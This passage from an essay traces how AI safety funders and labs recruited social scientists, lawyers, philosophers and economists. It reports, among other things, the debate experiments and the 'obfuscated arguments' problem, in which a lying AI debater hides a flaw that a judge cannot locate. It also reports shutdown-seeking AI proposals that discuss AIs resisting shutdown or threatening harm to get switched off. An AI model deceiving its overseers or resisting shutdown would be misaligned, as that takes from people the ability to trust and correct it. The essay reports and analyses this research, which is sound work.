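| Change the meaning of a vague statement when challenged | The opponent can question a copy of the debater saved when the statement was made |
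| Keep returning to claims that settle nothing | A debater pays part of the score to choose the next claim |
| Make a long argument with a flaw that nobody can locate | No solution found |

The last tactic creates what Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call the obfuscated arguments problem. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a huge number known to be the product of two primes that are extremely hard to find. Suppose a liar claims that it has no prime factors, arguing that it has none below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without partly solving the factoring problem. The liar can then split the next claim in the same way.

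Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to reject this argument, but they could write subtler ones for all the physics questions they were studying. If such an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 100 at random will miss the error 90% of the time. An honest argument with 1,000 true steps would look the same. The honest debater may be unable to point to the error, and the judge can't simply accept that there is one somewhere, because a liar could say the same about the honest argument.

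The PSPACE result had avoided this difficulty by assuming that debaters had unlimited computing power and could always find the flaw. Irving and others had seen years earlier that real debaters might not be able to. The human debates added evidence that a liar could often exploit this weakness in ordinary language, but the evidence is fairly weak. Barnes told Filan that the researchers had not robustly shown the problem by experiment. They had written some of these arguments and judged from reading them that a practised liar could produce more. A psychologist might have tested how often the arguments misled judges.

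Barnes and Christiano did the research for this stage of the project, with help from colleagues and contractors. They do not credit Ouyang. The human debates OpenAI commissioned therefore produced an important result, but the people who found it were an existing staff member and a researcher who had come from another AI company.

### A finding that reduced the need for social scientists

The result led the researchers to conclude that debate was less powerful than they had hoped, and they began to look for ways to trust what a model learns from its training data. They wrote that this work was probably better suited to machine learning experiments or theory than to experiments on people. By April 2021 Barnes had stopped working on debate, and Christiano had left OpenAI to start a research organisation.

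This is better evidence of a changed agenda than anything available for CSET or RAND's report on model weights, because the researchers explained how the finding affected their next steps. The evidence is clearer for their own agenda than for OpenAI's. The change went against the original call, since it left less work for specialists in human experiments.

Ouyang's career moved in the same direction. His publication list, *Long Ouyang*, includes a cognitive science conference paper from 2018 and then, from 2020, a series of papers on training language models with human feedback. He was a cognitive scientist who joined OpenAI's safety research, but he made his name there in machine learning. He was lead author of the best-known paper in the series, in which OpenAI used people's judgements to teach models to follow instructions.

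### Debate after 2020

Other groups took up the experiments. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a researcher describes hiring half of New York University's debate team to argue over questions about stories that the judges had not read. Judges who guessed would have been right half the time. They did significantly better after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. This supports Irving and Askell's hope that people can be good enough judges, though only for one kind of question. The student debaters filled the role of the skilled liars Irving and Askell had wanted, but they were paid participants and did not set the questions.

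By 2024 AI systems could argue well enough to replace human debaters, but the question about human judges remained. Akbir Khan, Dan Valentine and John Hughes ran similar tests with AI debaters and won a best paper award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. In another talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman described a research programme on debates between AI systems with a human moderator, and traced it partly to the work of Irving, Askell and Barnes. In this version, people should end up understanding for themselves why an answer is correct.

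The theoretical paper *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why obfuscated arguments are hard to avoid. It argues that an AI may reach an answer through a short chain of reasoning that people can't follow, while the version they can follow is too long for the AI to write out. The debaters must then explore the long version using only what they know from the short one, and may be unable to find an error in it.

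In 2025 theorists proposed a form of debate in which, under certain assumptions, an honest system could win without much more computation than a dishonest one. Researchers disagreed about how much this helped in practice. Some also wanted new experiments with well-trained human judges, and argued for a high standard of reliability rather than a small improvement over a baseline, a choice Barnes's team had also faced in 2019.

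### How many social scientists?

The title of Irving and Askell's paper became a slogan among effective altruists. Vael Gates, who has a doctorate in computational cognitive science, argued in the forum post *Social scientists interested in AI safety* that people had read it too broadly. Gates estimated that there were zero to two suitable jobs a year, all for excellent researchers who could run experiments on people, program and work with machine learning specialists. These requirements would rule out an economist with a master's degree and no programming experience.

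Gates had looked for this work and seemed well qualified, having run an experiment with thousands of participants. OpenAI and Ought were hiring around the time of the paper, and DeepMind, which Irving had joined, later advertised one post. An applicant for that post told Gates that the early interviews covered neural networks, coding and algorithms, but not research on human subjects. The estimate is one job-seeker's impression, and Gates put a question mark after it.

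The broad reading comes partly from the paper. Irving and Askell said applicants did not need machine learning, and named disciplines as far apart as law and neuroscience. They also imagined a project in which many social scientists would oversee perhaps tens of thousands of people judging debates. Gates's account is a better description of the jobs that existed than of what Irving and Askell wrote.

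Several readers objected that there could be plenty of useful work even if there were few jobs. One thought the field could absorb more than 5,000 social scientists over 30 years. Another, who had worked on AI safety projects for the British government, had found sociologists very useful there. Gates's count of jobs and the critics' estimates of need may both be right. But the number of jobs shows what funders and companies were prepared to pay for, and by that measure social science was a very small part of the agenda.

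Gates gave another reason why the call might attract few people. Gates had gone into psychology to understand how people work, and running human experiments that copied AI experiments as closely as possible sounded "not fun" because they did not have that aim.

Later recruitment at OpenAI puts more weight on technical skills. The company's advertisement for a *Research Engineer, Human-Centered AI* describes a job that includes work on how people supervise AI models. Its list of desirable qualities starts with experience of machine learning software and mentions an interest or background in cognitive or social science further down. The post suits a machine learning engineer who is interested in people, whereas the 2019 call sought social scientists and did not require them to know machine learning.

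### The 2026 study of research on people

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and AI ethics, and interviewed 17 of them, about why so few in these fields study human subjects. Most were recruited through a conference on safe and ethical AI. Of the 93, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 studied AI in its social setting, 25 worked on governance and 10 on ethical or other normative questions. Respondents rated how often they used various kinds of human research, how useful they would find them, and what stood in the way.

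In every group, people valued human research more than they practised it. Technical researchers had a weaker preference for human methods over computational ones than researchers who studied AI in its social setting, and they collaborated less with other disciplines. The biggest obstacle was lack of time, which averaged 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by lack of funding at 2.3. Bo and colleagues, who all do human research themselves, acknowledge that their sample isn't representative, since people who volunteer for a study about such research are probably more sympathetic to it than their peers.

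Two interviewees described a large difference in cost between research with human participants and computational work. One had planned a study of how people interact with AI, using methods from neuroscience, that would have cost about $300,000, but had to drop it after losing a major grant. The other put the cost of computational work at less than $1,000 a paper. The typical gap may be much smaller, since these figures come from only two people and the first describes an unusually expensive project. Computational work can also cost far more when it involves training large models. Still, an experiment that requires recruiting and paying participants will often cost more than testing an existing model.

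Bo and colleagues also claim that major grants, such as OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, have favoured technical work, and that technical wording discourages other researchers from applying. The evidence for this claim, which they make in their discussion, is thin because they give only two examples and did not count grants or compare applicants. One interviewee who reviews grant applications said funders had begun to include more research on AI's social side.

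Bo and colleagues call training with human feedback the most established way in which AI researchers involve people, citing the paper Ouyang led. They complain that this method treats a person as a source of training data and not as someone to study. Irving and Askell had wanted social scientists because they thought researchers could not safely collect such data without studying the people who supplied it.

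## Lawyers and the funding of work on law and AI risk

Open Philanthropy paid a law school to study AI before OpenAI included law among the disciplines it wanted in 2019. In May 2017 it recommended $1,536,222 for the University of California, Los Angeles, where the law professors Edward Parson and Richard Re planned to hire two fellows for three years. Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* describes the subject only as governance and policy issues related to advanced AI, so the professors could largely choose their own questions. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which had 28 staff by the end of 2025, began in a student group.

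### From Harvard to LawAI

The idea for the Legal Priorities Project came from the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in autumn 2018. The founders announced the project in August 2020, with Christoph Winter as its leader. The other founders were Eric Martínez of MIT, Jonas Schuett of Goethe University Frankfurt, and Cullen O'Keefe, who worked at OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. By then Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, had provided two rounds of funding. At first the project worked on AI, synthetic biology, extreme climate change and the design of institutions.

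In its research agenda, published in January 2021, the Legal Priorities Project argued that legal scholars should choose their subjects by importance. It put AI first among its four focus areas and suggested research projects for each. AI became its main subject only later. In its report on 2022, the organisation said that AI would become more central in 2023, continuing a shift that had begun the year before. It now expected transformative AI sooner, and thought that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made legal academics and policymakers take AI more seriously. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had made the same people wary of longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a moral priority. By August 2024 the organisation had its present name, according to EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI*, and it now works only on AI.

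These reasons point more to a common cause than to an instruction from a funder. The founders had picked AI as a subject well before ChatGPT, but outside events helped make it the only subject.

Donors may still have mattered. The project had relied mainly on large grantmakers in the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy's published grants to it are small, at $170,000 for general support and $75,000 for a summer fellowship in law and AI. A much larger sum, $4,974,689, came through National Philanthropic Trust in 2024, according to the tax filings in Grantable's *Legal Priorities Inc*. That is almost as much as the $5.1 million of expenses in LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The trust passes on money for other donors, and the filings do not name them, so one can't compare the donor's questions with the institute's.

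### Who got in

The founders of the Legal Priorities Project were credentialed insiders who set it up to serve priorities they already held. Their early hiring followed the same pattern. In 2022 the project advertised four posts for senior researchers and received 79 applications, about half from people who already held professorships or lectureships. It made one offer, to Matthijs Maas, who had already written about military AI and global catastrophe. The project called hiring senior researchers its main bottleneck because most applicants, though often highly qualified, were very new to its priorities.

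Its summer institute that year was meant for people with less exposure to these ideas, and 402 of the 473 applicants knew little or nothing about longtermism. They took 14 of the 35 places, so about 3.5% of them attended, compared with about 30% of the applicants who knew more. Some of that gap may reflect stronger applications, since people familiar with a subject can better explain why they want to study it.

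A writing competition was more open to outsiders. It offered prizes of $2,500 to $30,000 for papers on how cost-benefit analysis should deal with catastrophic risks. The organisers anonymised the entries, and people outside the project's staff judged them. A former fellow of the project won first prize, but the two second prizes went to Daniel Farber and Michael Livermore, both established law professors. The competition was a simple way to recruit scholars by commissioning work, although its question concerned catastrophic risk in general rather than AI in particular.

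### What funders asked of lawyers

The passage on law in Coefficient Giving's governance call, which was open by 2024, sets out five tasks. Lawyers could:

- develop and test legal frameworks for governing AI;
- study issues such as liability and antitrust;
- find legal tools for putting broad policy ideas into practice;
- encourage sound drafting of important AI policies;
- explain the legal side of various policy proposals.

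In most of these tasks, the funder already had a view of the danger and wanted lawyers to work out which remedies were legally possible. Liability mattered because it changes what a careless company has to pay, and antitrust mattered because competition law might prevent rival companies from agreeing to slow down.

Coefficient Giving would pay for legal analysis, training, the general costs of an existing organisation, or other projects such as conferences. It preferred research that was aimed at a specific audience and could affect policy or strategy. By October 2024 it had so many strong applications that it raised its standard and began to reject some it would previously have taken further.

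On 7 May 2026, the Anthropic Institute, a research group inside Anthropic, published questions less closely tied to catastrophe. Anthropic (2026) asked which parts of existing law could be adapted to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and which parts already apply to agents but shouldn't. It suggested that the law on abandoned ships is relevant to agents that run without human oversight.

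Maritime law has long had rules for valuable and dangerous property that nobody is steering, including who may take control of a derelict ship, what reward they can claim and when an owner must pay to remove a wreck. A court might face similar questions about an AI agent that kept trading after its owner went bankrupt. But unlike a ship, an agent might copy itself elsewhere, and it might not have a registered owner, as most ships do. Anthropic also asked whether agents could have a unique identity that they reliably report even when no human controls them, which would serve some of the purposes of a ship's registration.

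Anthropic wrote these questions with its staff and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. The company invited people to work on them through a funded four-month fellowship and promised to revise the list as it learned more. A maritime lawyer who joined to study derelict ships would be a clear case of commissioned recruitment, and the lawyer's findings could in principle change the next version of the list.

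### Liability, a question already on the list

Funders had been asking about liability since the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, took up the question in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which he circulated in early 2024. Tort law lets victims sue the people who harmed them, but after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Weil proposed that courts award extra damages when an AI system does limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. This would give companies a reason to avoid risking harms they could never pay for.

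Weil looks like a real outsider. Before joining Touro he worked on climate policy, including at the White House Council on Environmental Quality, according to Center for AI Policy's *Gabriel Weil*. Open Philanthropy's *Touro College & University System AI Governance Legal Research* records a modest grant of $19,783 for a research assistant, travel and other expenses. Touro Law's *Faculty Spotlight Gabriel Weil* reports the grant alongside press coverage of Weil's argument, so the argument was already public when the school announced the grant. The money probably helped Weil continue his work on the subject rather than drawing him to it.

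If so, this case only weakly supports the agenda-first account, even though the funder had listed the question. A teacher of tort law could easily have thought to study liability without a funder's help, and interest in AI was high after ChatGPT's release.

Weil has since become a senior fellow at LawAI, which has its own programme on liability and insurance, and he advises legislators. LawAI's featured publications for 2025 include a second paper of his, *Instrument Choice in AI Governance*, whose subtitle calls liability "the indispensable core". Coefficient Giving's governance call lists a different tort paper, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, as an example of research it could fund. There is no sign that Weil's argument changed what Coefficient Giving funds.

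### Should an AI agent obey the law?

In 2025 O'Keefe, Winter, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Janna Tay published *Law-Following AI* in the Fordham Law Review. They proposed designing AI agents to refuse illegal actions, whereas liability determines which person or company pays after an agent does something illegal. If an official ordered an unlawful search of a critic's private messages, for example, a human subordinate might refuse, but an agent built only to obey would carry out the search.

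Neither the 2015 list nor the governance call's passage on law includes the general question of whether AI agents should obey the law. The closest question on the 2015 list was whether autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law. O'Keefe and Winter both work for LawAI, so its donors helped pay for the article, but no donor had publicly asked for it.

The article shows that funded lawyers can add a question of their own. But it is not good evidence for the newcomer-first account, because O'Keefe and Winter had helped found the institution. Tay is closer to a recruit, having worked for the Legal Priorities Project or attended one of its programmes before starting a working group on law and AI.

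The idea spread quickly among academics and reached policymakers. In July 2025 Winter recommended it to a committee of the European Parliament. That August LawAI held a conference in Cambridge for about 25 scholars and offered presenters $1,000 each, according to LawAI's *Workshop on Law-Following AI*. In January 2026 researchers from many universities published *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, which describes an emerging field that uses legal rules and methods to guide the design of AI systems.

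There is less evidence that funders or companies took up the idea. Anthropic's 2026 questions include how agents could be adapted to fit existing laws, which is close to what O'Keefe and colleagues proposed, but Anthropic did not credit the article. The clearest change is in LawAI's own recruitment. The institute's founders first raised the question of law-following AI, and it now pays other lawyers to work on it as one of two main subjects of its 2027 *Summer Research Fellowship (Legal Frontiers)*.

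### Professors with their own list

Some law professors set out research questions without waiting for a funder to do so. In March 2024, Arbel, Copus and six colleagues published a research agenda, *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety*, and invited other scholars to join them. Manifund's *Funding a consortium of legal scholars and academics doing AI safety* describes three of the eight, Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Kevin Frazier, as current law professors with papers in prestigious journals. Salib has also written about rights for AI systems with the philosopher Simon Goldstein.

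This is better evidence for the newcomer-first account than *Law-Following AI*, but not everyone in the group was new to the field. Noam Kolt had advised Google DeepMind and helped test GPT-4 for OpenAI, according to Hebrew University's *Noam Kolt*, and had become an affiliate of the Legal Priorities Project in 2022. The list also appeared more than a year after ChatGPT's release.

The Manifund request was for a symposium on AI safety in a leading law review. If no such journal was interested, the professors could spend the money on another project, as long as it reduced existential risk by making AI safety more prominent in law. Two others of the eight, Alan Rozenshtein and Chinmayi Sharma, were working with LawAI by 2025, so the institute had begun to draw in professors who were already writing on the subject.

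### Paying lawyers to change subject

LawAI now recruits much more widely than the Legal Priorities Project did. Applications for its seasonal fellowships rose from 638 in 2024 to 6,089 in 2025. The 2027 summer fellowship lasts ten weeks and pays $18,000 in the United States and £10,000 in Britain and the EU. Past fellows include law professors, and applicants need no AI research experience. The programme has also drawn practising lawyers. Alexandra Jumper, who had worked for a law firm and as an attorney adviser at the State Department, became a LawAI researcher after a fellowship.

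LawAI's *Law & AI Academic Fellowship* offers a larger sum to people at an earlier stage: $130,000 a year for two years for those who hope to become law professors in the United States. Fellows would spend most of that time writing articles and would not have to teach. Established professors are more likely to find a summer's pay or a sabbatical grant like Longview's. Open Philanthropy has also funded efforts to build up the subject in universities, including a grant of $846,265 (*The Vista Institute for AI Policy AI Law Field Building*).

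LawAI expects applicants and university hiring committees to worry about fellows' independence. It promises academic fellows that donors will not influence their selection or direct their research. Fellows can choose their own questions, publish without approval and criticise LawAI or its funders. They can also decline to join its consulting work for corporate and government clients.

These promises are fairly strong, but they mostly protect scholars after LawAI has chosen them. LawAI selects fellows partly by how well their interests match its own, and it considers whether their research could address changes at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution. That standard is close to the definition of transformative AI, so a lawyer who expects AI to be an ordinary technology may have trouble being selected. Ahmed and colleagues' concern about community-building and shared premises therefore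 applies to the fellowship even if no donor contacts a fellow. LawAI also discloses that some of its employees have donated to it and may influence hiring.

Participants' published comments are favourable, as one would expect in an annual report. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, left the 2025 workshop with ideas for papers and "future research agendas". Another participant said they strongly disagreed with some of the speakers.

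One fellow's work is more informative than the testimonials. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, used a LawAI fellowship to study AI agents whose goals conflict with people's. In Thompson's model, limited budgets and the threat of government sanctions can make such agents behave normally. If that holds outside the model, laws and markets could prevent some of the harm that others expect technical safety research to prevent. LawAI featured the result in its annual report although it makes one of the field's central fears look less urgent, but the result also suits an institute that wants law to play a larger part.

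## The Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellowship

In August 2022 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that Dan Hendrycks directs, advertised for philosophers to spend seven months clarifying ideas about AI risk. It published its questions in advance and fixed the dates and the pay. Applications closed on 7 October, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, so no one applied because of ChatGPT. The fellowship is the closest case to a clean test of commissioned recruitment, although a proper test would also follow the philosophers the Center rejected.

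### Terms and cost

According to the Center for AI Safety's *About Us*, the concepts of AI safety were still "nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined", and philosophers were particularly suited to clarifying them. The advertisement, PhilJobs' *Research Fellow*, grouped its suggested questions under four headings:

- moral decision-making, such as whether AI should follow people's values or their intentions;
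- risk and strategy, including how advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence;
- tensions in design, such as whether AI should be centralised and how to avoid building AI that seeks power;
- criticism of the existing literature, including its flaws and any risks it had overlooked.

These were only examples, and under the last heading the Center invited philosophers to attack the field's own arguments. A sceptic therefore had more reason to apply to the fellowship than to answer Longview's later call on power concentration, which started from three propositions.

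Applicants could be anyone from doctoral students to professors and needed no experience of AI. The Center offered each fellow a $60,000 grant and $20,000 for housing from 9 January to 4 August 2023, equivalent to about $137,000 a year, which is close to what LawAI now offers its academic fellows. *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) also advertised the programme to effective altruists, so it may have attracted some insiders. Zhang wrote in the comments that fellows would work full-time on fellowship research and do anything unrelated in their free time.

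Fellows chose their own projects, with help from the Center for AI Safety, and attended seminars and reading groups. The Center's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* lists 13 guest speakers. Nine were philosophers or ethicists, including Peter Railton and Hilary Greaves. The other four were AI researchers, two of them from DeepMind.

The Center advertised eight vacancies and promised a community of 8 to 15 fellows. Its news from 2023 covers papers by ten philosophers, though some may have been co-authors from outside the programme. At least two fellows already held academic posts, Simon Goldstein as an associate professor at Australian Catholic University and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini as an assistant professor at Rutgers University–Newark.

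Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) dates Open Philanthropy's grant of $1,433,000 to February 2023. The grant also paid for a workshop on how well AI systems withstand attempts to fool them, and for prizes in safety competitions at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Ten fellows at $80,000 each would have cost $800,000, a little more than half of the grant. The Center had published its questions six months before the award. The public record suggests that the Center set the questions and Open Philanthropy funded the programme, although the two may have discussed it earlier.

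### What the fellows wrote

The Center for AI Safety at first reported 18 papers, on subjects including interpretability, corrigibility (roughly, whether an AI lets people correct it or switch it off) and worlds with several powerful AI systems. It later raised the count to more than 25. The table sorts 14 of them by the advertised question each most resembles.

| Advertised question | Papers |
|---|---|
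| How can AI behave more ethically? | *Is Deontological AI Safe?*; *Absolutist AI* |
| How could AI cause a catastrophe, and what would reduce the risk? | *AI Deception*; *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* |
| Should AI be centralised? | *The Polarity Problem* |
| How can one avoid building AI that seeks power? | *Shutdown-Seeking AI*; *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI*; *The Shutdown Problem* |
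| Are the field's arguments flawed? | *There Are No Coherence Theorems*; *Instrumental Convergence?* |
| No close match | *AI Wellbeing*; *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*; *AI Language Models Cannot Replace Human Research Participants*; *Predicting and Preferring* |

Judging by their titles, which are only a rough guide, ten of the 14 papers fit a question on the Center's list. The paper on representation concerns interpretability, which the advertisement did not mention but which already interested many people in the field. Most of the fellows' work therefore looks commissioned. Elliott Thornley, however, had probably started thinking about coherence theorems before the programme began, since his draft on them appeared only six weeks into it, on 20 February.

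### An AI that seeks its own shutdown

A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues described this difficulty in 2015. Thornley defines the resulting design problem as building an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

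Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, give up the condition that the AI should not try to cause its own shutdown. Pamela Robinson is a philosopher who worked with Goldstein on the paper. They propose an AI whose only final goal is to shut down, in an environment that keeps it from doing so too soon. One of their examples concerns an AI that might learn to hack:

1. Its designers lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens only to someone who can crack the codes.
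2. They offer to open the safe if the AI completes certain tasks.
3. If the AI can't hack, it does the tasks, because it has no other way to reach the button.
4. If it has learned to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down.

So the dangerous ability triggers the shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson also think this goal is less likely than others to lead to extreme behaviour. An AI with the goal of making at least a thousand paperclips could never be certain that it had succeeded, so it might use more and more resources to make extra ones. Once an AI has shut down, it can't do anything more to make sure it has met its goal.

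Soares and colleagues had objected that such an AI would manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson answer that this would usually be harmless, since the AI would stop working and its designers could try again. Their answer is weaker if the AI can do a lot of damage first. When their draft appeared on the forum LessWrong in May 2023, one reader pointed out that the easiest way for an AI to get itself shut down might be to do something terrible, such as threatening to blow up a building. Another reader suggested giving in to plausible threats immediately, but that works only if people hear about the threat before the AI acts on it.

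### Can things go well or badly for an AI?

The other example is *AI Wellbeing*. In a summary of the paper, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say the fellowship supported it. The full version (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) concentrates on language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with written records of what the agent has observed, planned and aimed for. Researchers at Stanford and Google had put such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what they would like to do there and used the answers in its planning.

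According to many philosophical theories, wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The agent seems to want a party in this sense. Other philosophers hold that a desire is a mental representation that has a certain content and can affect behaviour. The agent has something like that too, because a sentence in its files states the goal and helps determine what it does. According to one leading theory of wellbeing, someone's life goes well to the extent that their desires are satisfied. If the agent has desires and this theory is right, a successful party is good for it.

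To the objection that the agent may feel nothing, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that it might be conscious on some theories. They also question whether wellbeing requires consciousness. They imagine a being that behaves like an ordinary person but has no experiences, and suppose that its achievements do nothing for its wellbeing. If it then gained a single, constant experience of a plain white field, it would be conscious, but it seems odd that its achievements should start to contribute to its wellbeing as a result.

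The example is effective against the view that any consciousness at all would be enough, but it has less force against the view that a being must be able to feel good or bad about what happens to it. Veit maintains in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* that sentience is still required. Fanciullo (2025) argues in *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* that the best versions of the main theories of wellbeing don't imply that any current AI has it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not claim to have proved their case, but they recommend extreme caution because there is a significant chance that they are right.

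*Shutdown-seeking AI* is about protecting people from AI, as the Center had asked. *AI Wellbeing* asks whether people might harm AI, and the answer could matter for the shutdown proposal. If satisfied desires are what make a life go well, an AI that wants only to shut down would be badly off for as long as it was in use.

Philosophers had already discussed AI wellbeing when the Center added the question to its list. *The Pain Axis* (2026) cites Thomas Metzinger's 2021 work among earlier discussions of whether AI could have welfare. The fellowship gave two philosophers time to work on the question.

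### "This has been proposed before"

The Center published drafts halfway through the programme to get comments, as *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables* explains. Several readers of the shutdown draft said the idea was not new. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer well known on the forum, said the draft's own citations showed this. Goldstein asked for an earlier work that proposed an AI with the goal of shutting down. Gwern had not kept track of any because the idea did not seem useful. Another reader remembered discussions scattered through ten years of comment threads, under many different terms, but had no link.

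Gwern was partly right about the citations. The draft cites a 2016 paper by Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter on when an AI might prefer to shut down. In 2026 the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer developed the idea further in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. He names the 2016 paper as related work but considers Goldstein and Robinson's paper closer to his own. He credits them with discussing both an AI that gains access to the button through dangerous abilities and one that is offered access in exchange for work. The general idea was therefore older than the fellowship, but the forum readers did not identify an earlier source for the whole proposal.

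The two sides had different standards for what counts as known. A philosopher at the Center said that when refereeing for journals, he called a paper derivative only if he could name the published work it repeated. Long-standing forum members considered an idea familiar if people had already discussed and dismissed it in comments. Outsiders can't search the memories of people who have read a forum for ten years, so they sometimes spend months on an idea that a regular reader could have criticised in an afternoon. Forum readers may also lose useful ideas if nobody writes them up in a form that others can find. Conitzer could build on a journal article much more easily than on a half-remembered comment.

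The dispute over originality also distracted from better objections. Gwern asked what it would mean for an AI to shut "itself" down if many copies and modified versions were running. The published article has a footnote on a similar danger, that an AI might identify with all its copies and destroy the world to be sure of shutting them all down. The footnote credits an anonymous reviewer with the suggestion.

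Academic publication was not wholly independent of the Center either. Hendrycks and Kirk-Giannini edited a special issue on AI safety for the journal *Philosophical Studies*, which included Goldstein and Robinson's article. The issue helped give philosophers a formal literature to cite, but Hendrycks, who directed the commissioning organisation, also helped choose what entered that literature.

### The fellows and their questions by 2026

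Goldstein's career has changed the most visibly. According to Forethought's *Simon Goldstein*, he worked on philosophical logic before AI, and he now studies which economic and legal institutions would be best for a future with advanced AI. He also studies whether AIs have welfare and whether they should have rights. He is an associate professor at the University of Hong Kong and a senior visiting scholar at Forethought, the research organisation that later employed Davidson.

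The Center's advertisement did not mention rights for AI. Goldstein's interest in them follows naturally from his work on wellbeing, since a being that people can harm may have a claim to legal protection. The Center paid him to clarify concepts, and he has since worked with the law professor Peter Salib to help introduce the question of AI rights to the field of law. Forethought's support for Goldstein shows that at least one organisation in the field values this work, but it does not show that Forethought changed its agenda because of him.

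Robert Long, who co-wrote the paper on human research participants, has also continued to work on AI, writing about AI welfare with the philosopher Jeff Sebo and others. At least two of the ten philosophers on the Center's list have therefore stayed in the field, and the true number is probably higher. Kirk-Giannini's article on wellbeing came out in 2025, but the research dates from the fellowship, so it is weak evidence about what he did afterwards. Those who stayed may have done so partly because of ChatGPT, which was already out when the programme began.

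AI wellbeing is the question most likely to have passed from the fellows to an organisation, because the Center took it up in 2026. Its *New Research on AI Wellbeing* reports tests of 56 language models. The researchers studied "functional wellbeing", meaning behaviour that resembles signs of welfare in sentient beings, and took no position on whether the models are conscious. They compared the models' choices between experiences with their self-reports and the tone of their replies.

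The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* scores experiences on a scale where zero separates good from bad. Positive personal reflection scored 2.30 and coding 0.70, while users' attempts to break the model's restrictions scored −1.63. The researchers also trained inputs they called "euphorics", which raised the scores.

This is close to the fourth date in the test for a change of agenda, but the connection to the fellows is uncertain. None of the ten philosophers is among the study's 20 authors. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) traces the central method to earlier work by Mantas Mazeika, who is also one of the study's authors, and others. It also quotes the study's argument for taking functional wellbeing seriously, which cites Sebo and Long and the philosopher Jonathan Birch. Long and Hendrycks both link the study to the fellowship, though Long's paper on the Center's list was about a different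 subject. Hendrycks is the study's last author and Kirk-Giannini's fellow editor. Hendrycks could easily have become interested in wellbeing through the fellows, or through the wider debate that had begun before they arrived.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) observes that researchers generally treat AI welfare as an ethical issue, not a safety issue. Some, including Long and Sebo, have argued that AI welfare and safety may conflict, because safety tests often deceive a model about its situation, and this deception might be wrong if the model had interests.

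The Center had hoped to repeat the philosophy fellowship the following year if it went well. It returned to the format in 2026 with a three-month programme for economists, lawyers and scholars of international relations, citing the philosophers' output as evidence that such programmes succeed. The new fellows define their own research directions within broad subjects such as the distribution of power and wealth. They still need no AI research experience, but the Center prefers applicants who have already thought about how advanced AI affects their discipline.

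## Economists hired and funded by AI companies

The Center for AI Safety's 2026 programme gives economists three months to work on AI. AI companies can offer them permanent jobs and, unlike any foundation, records of how millions of people use the technology. These companies also profit from the products whose effects they pay economists to study. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all recruit economists, and each gives them a different amount of freedom.

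### Google DeepMind and the economy after AGI

In 2025 Google DeepMind advertised for a *Senior AI Economist* to study the economics of a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks. The research would cover what would still be scarce in that world and who would hold power and resources. DeepMind wanted work that went beyond near-term effects and questioned economists' usual assumptions. It also wanted simulations, including agent-based models, in which many simulated workers, buyers and firms follow simple rules and a researcher observes what happens when they interact.

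Applicants for the DeepMind job needed a doctorate in economics or equivalent experience, and a strong interest in AI's long-term effects. They did not need to have published on AI. The new economist would identify the key questions and help inform the company's strategy. DeepMind had therefore chosen the subject before hiring the economist, as the agenda-first account predicts, but it left much of the detailed agenda for the economist to decide.

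Google DeepMind made its AGI economist post more senior during the search. Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026) reports that the company was advertising for a senior economist in November 2025 and for a Chief AGI Economist by January. Another listing called the post Director of AGI Economics and added responsibility for building a research team. The description of the research hardly changed. Blockchain.News' *Google DeepMind Hires AGI Economics Director* (2026) dates the announcement of Alex Imas's appointment to 8 May 2026.

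Imas, a professor at the University of Chicago, works on behavioural economics, which studies how psychology affects economic choices. That background helps with the question about scarcity. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas suggested that human involvement might stay scarce. For example, patients may pay more for a diagnosis that a doctor delivers in person, even if machines do the rest of the doctor's work.

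Imas traced the idea partly to experiments on what people would pay for an art print. Participants who thought the print was unique valued it much more if a person had made it than if an AI had. Other participants, who were told there were 500 copies, valued the human-made print much less than the first group did, but valued the AI-made print just as much. Imas thinks that buyers of the unique print felt a connection to the artist.

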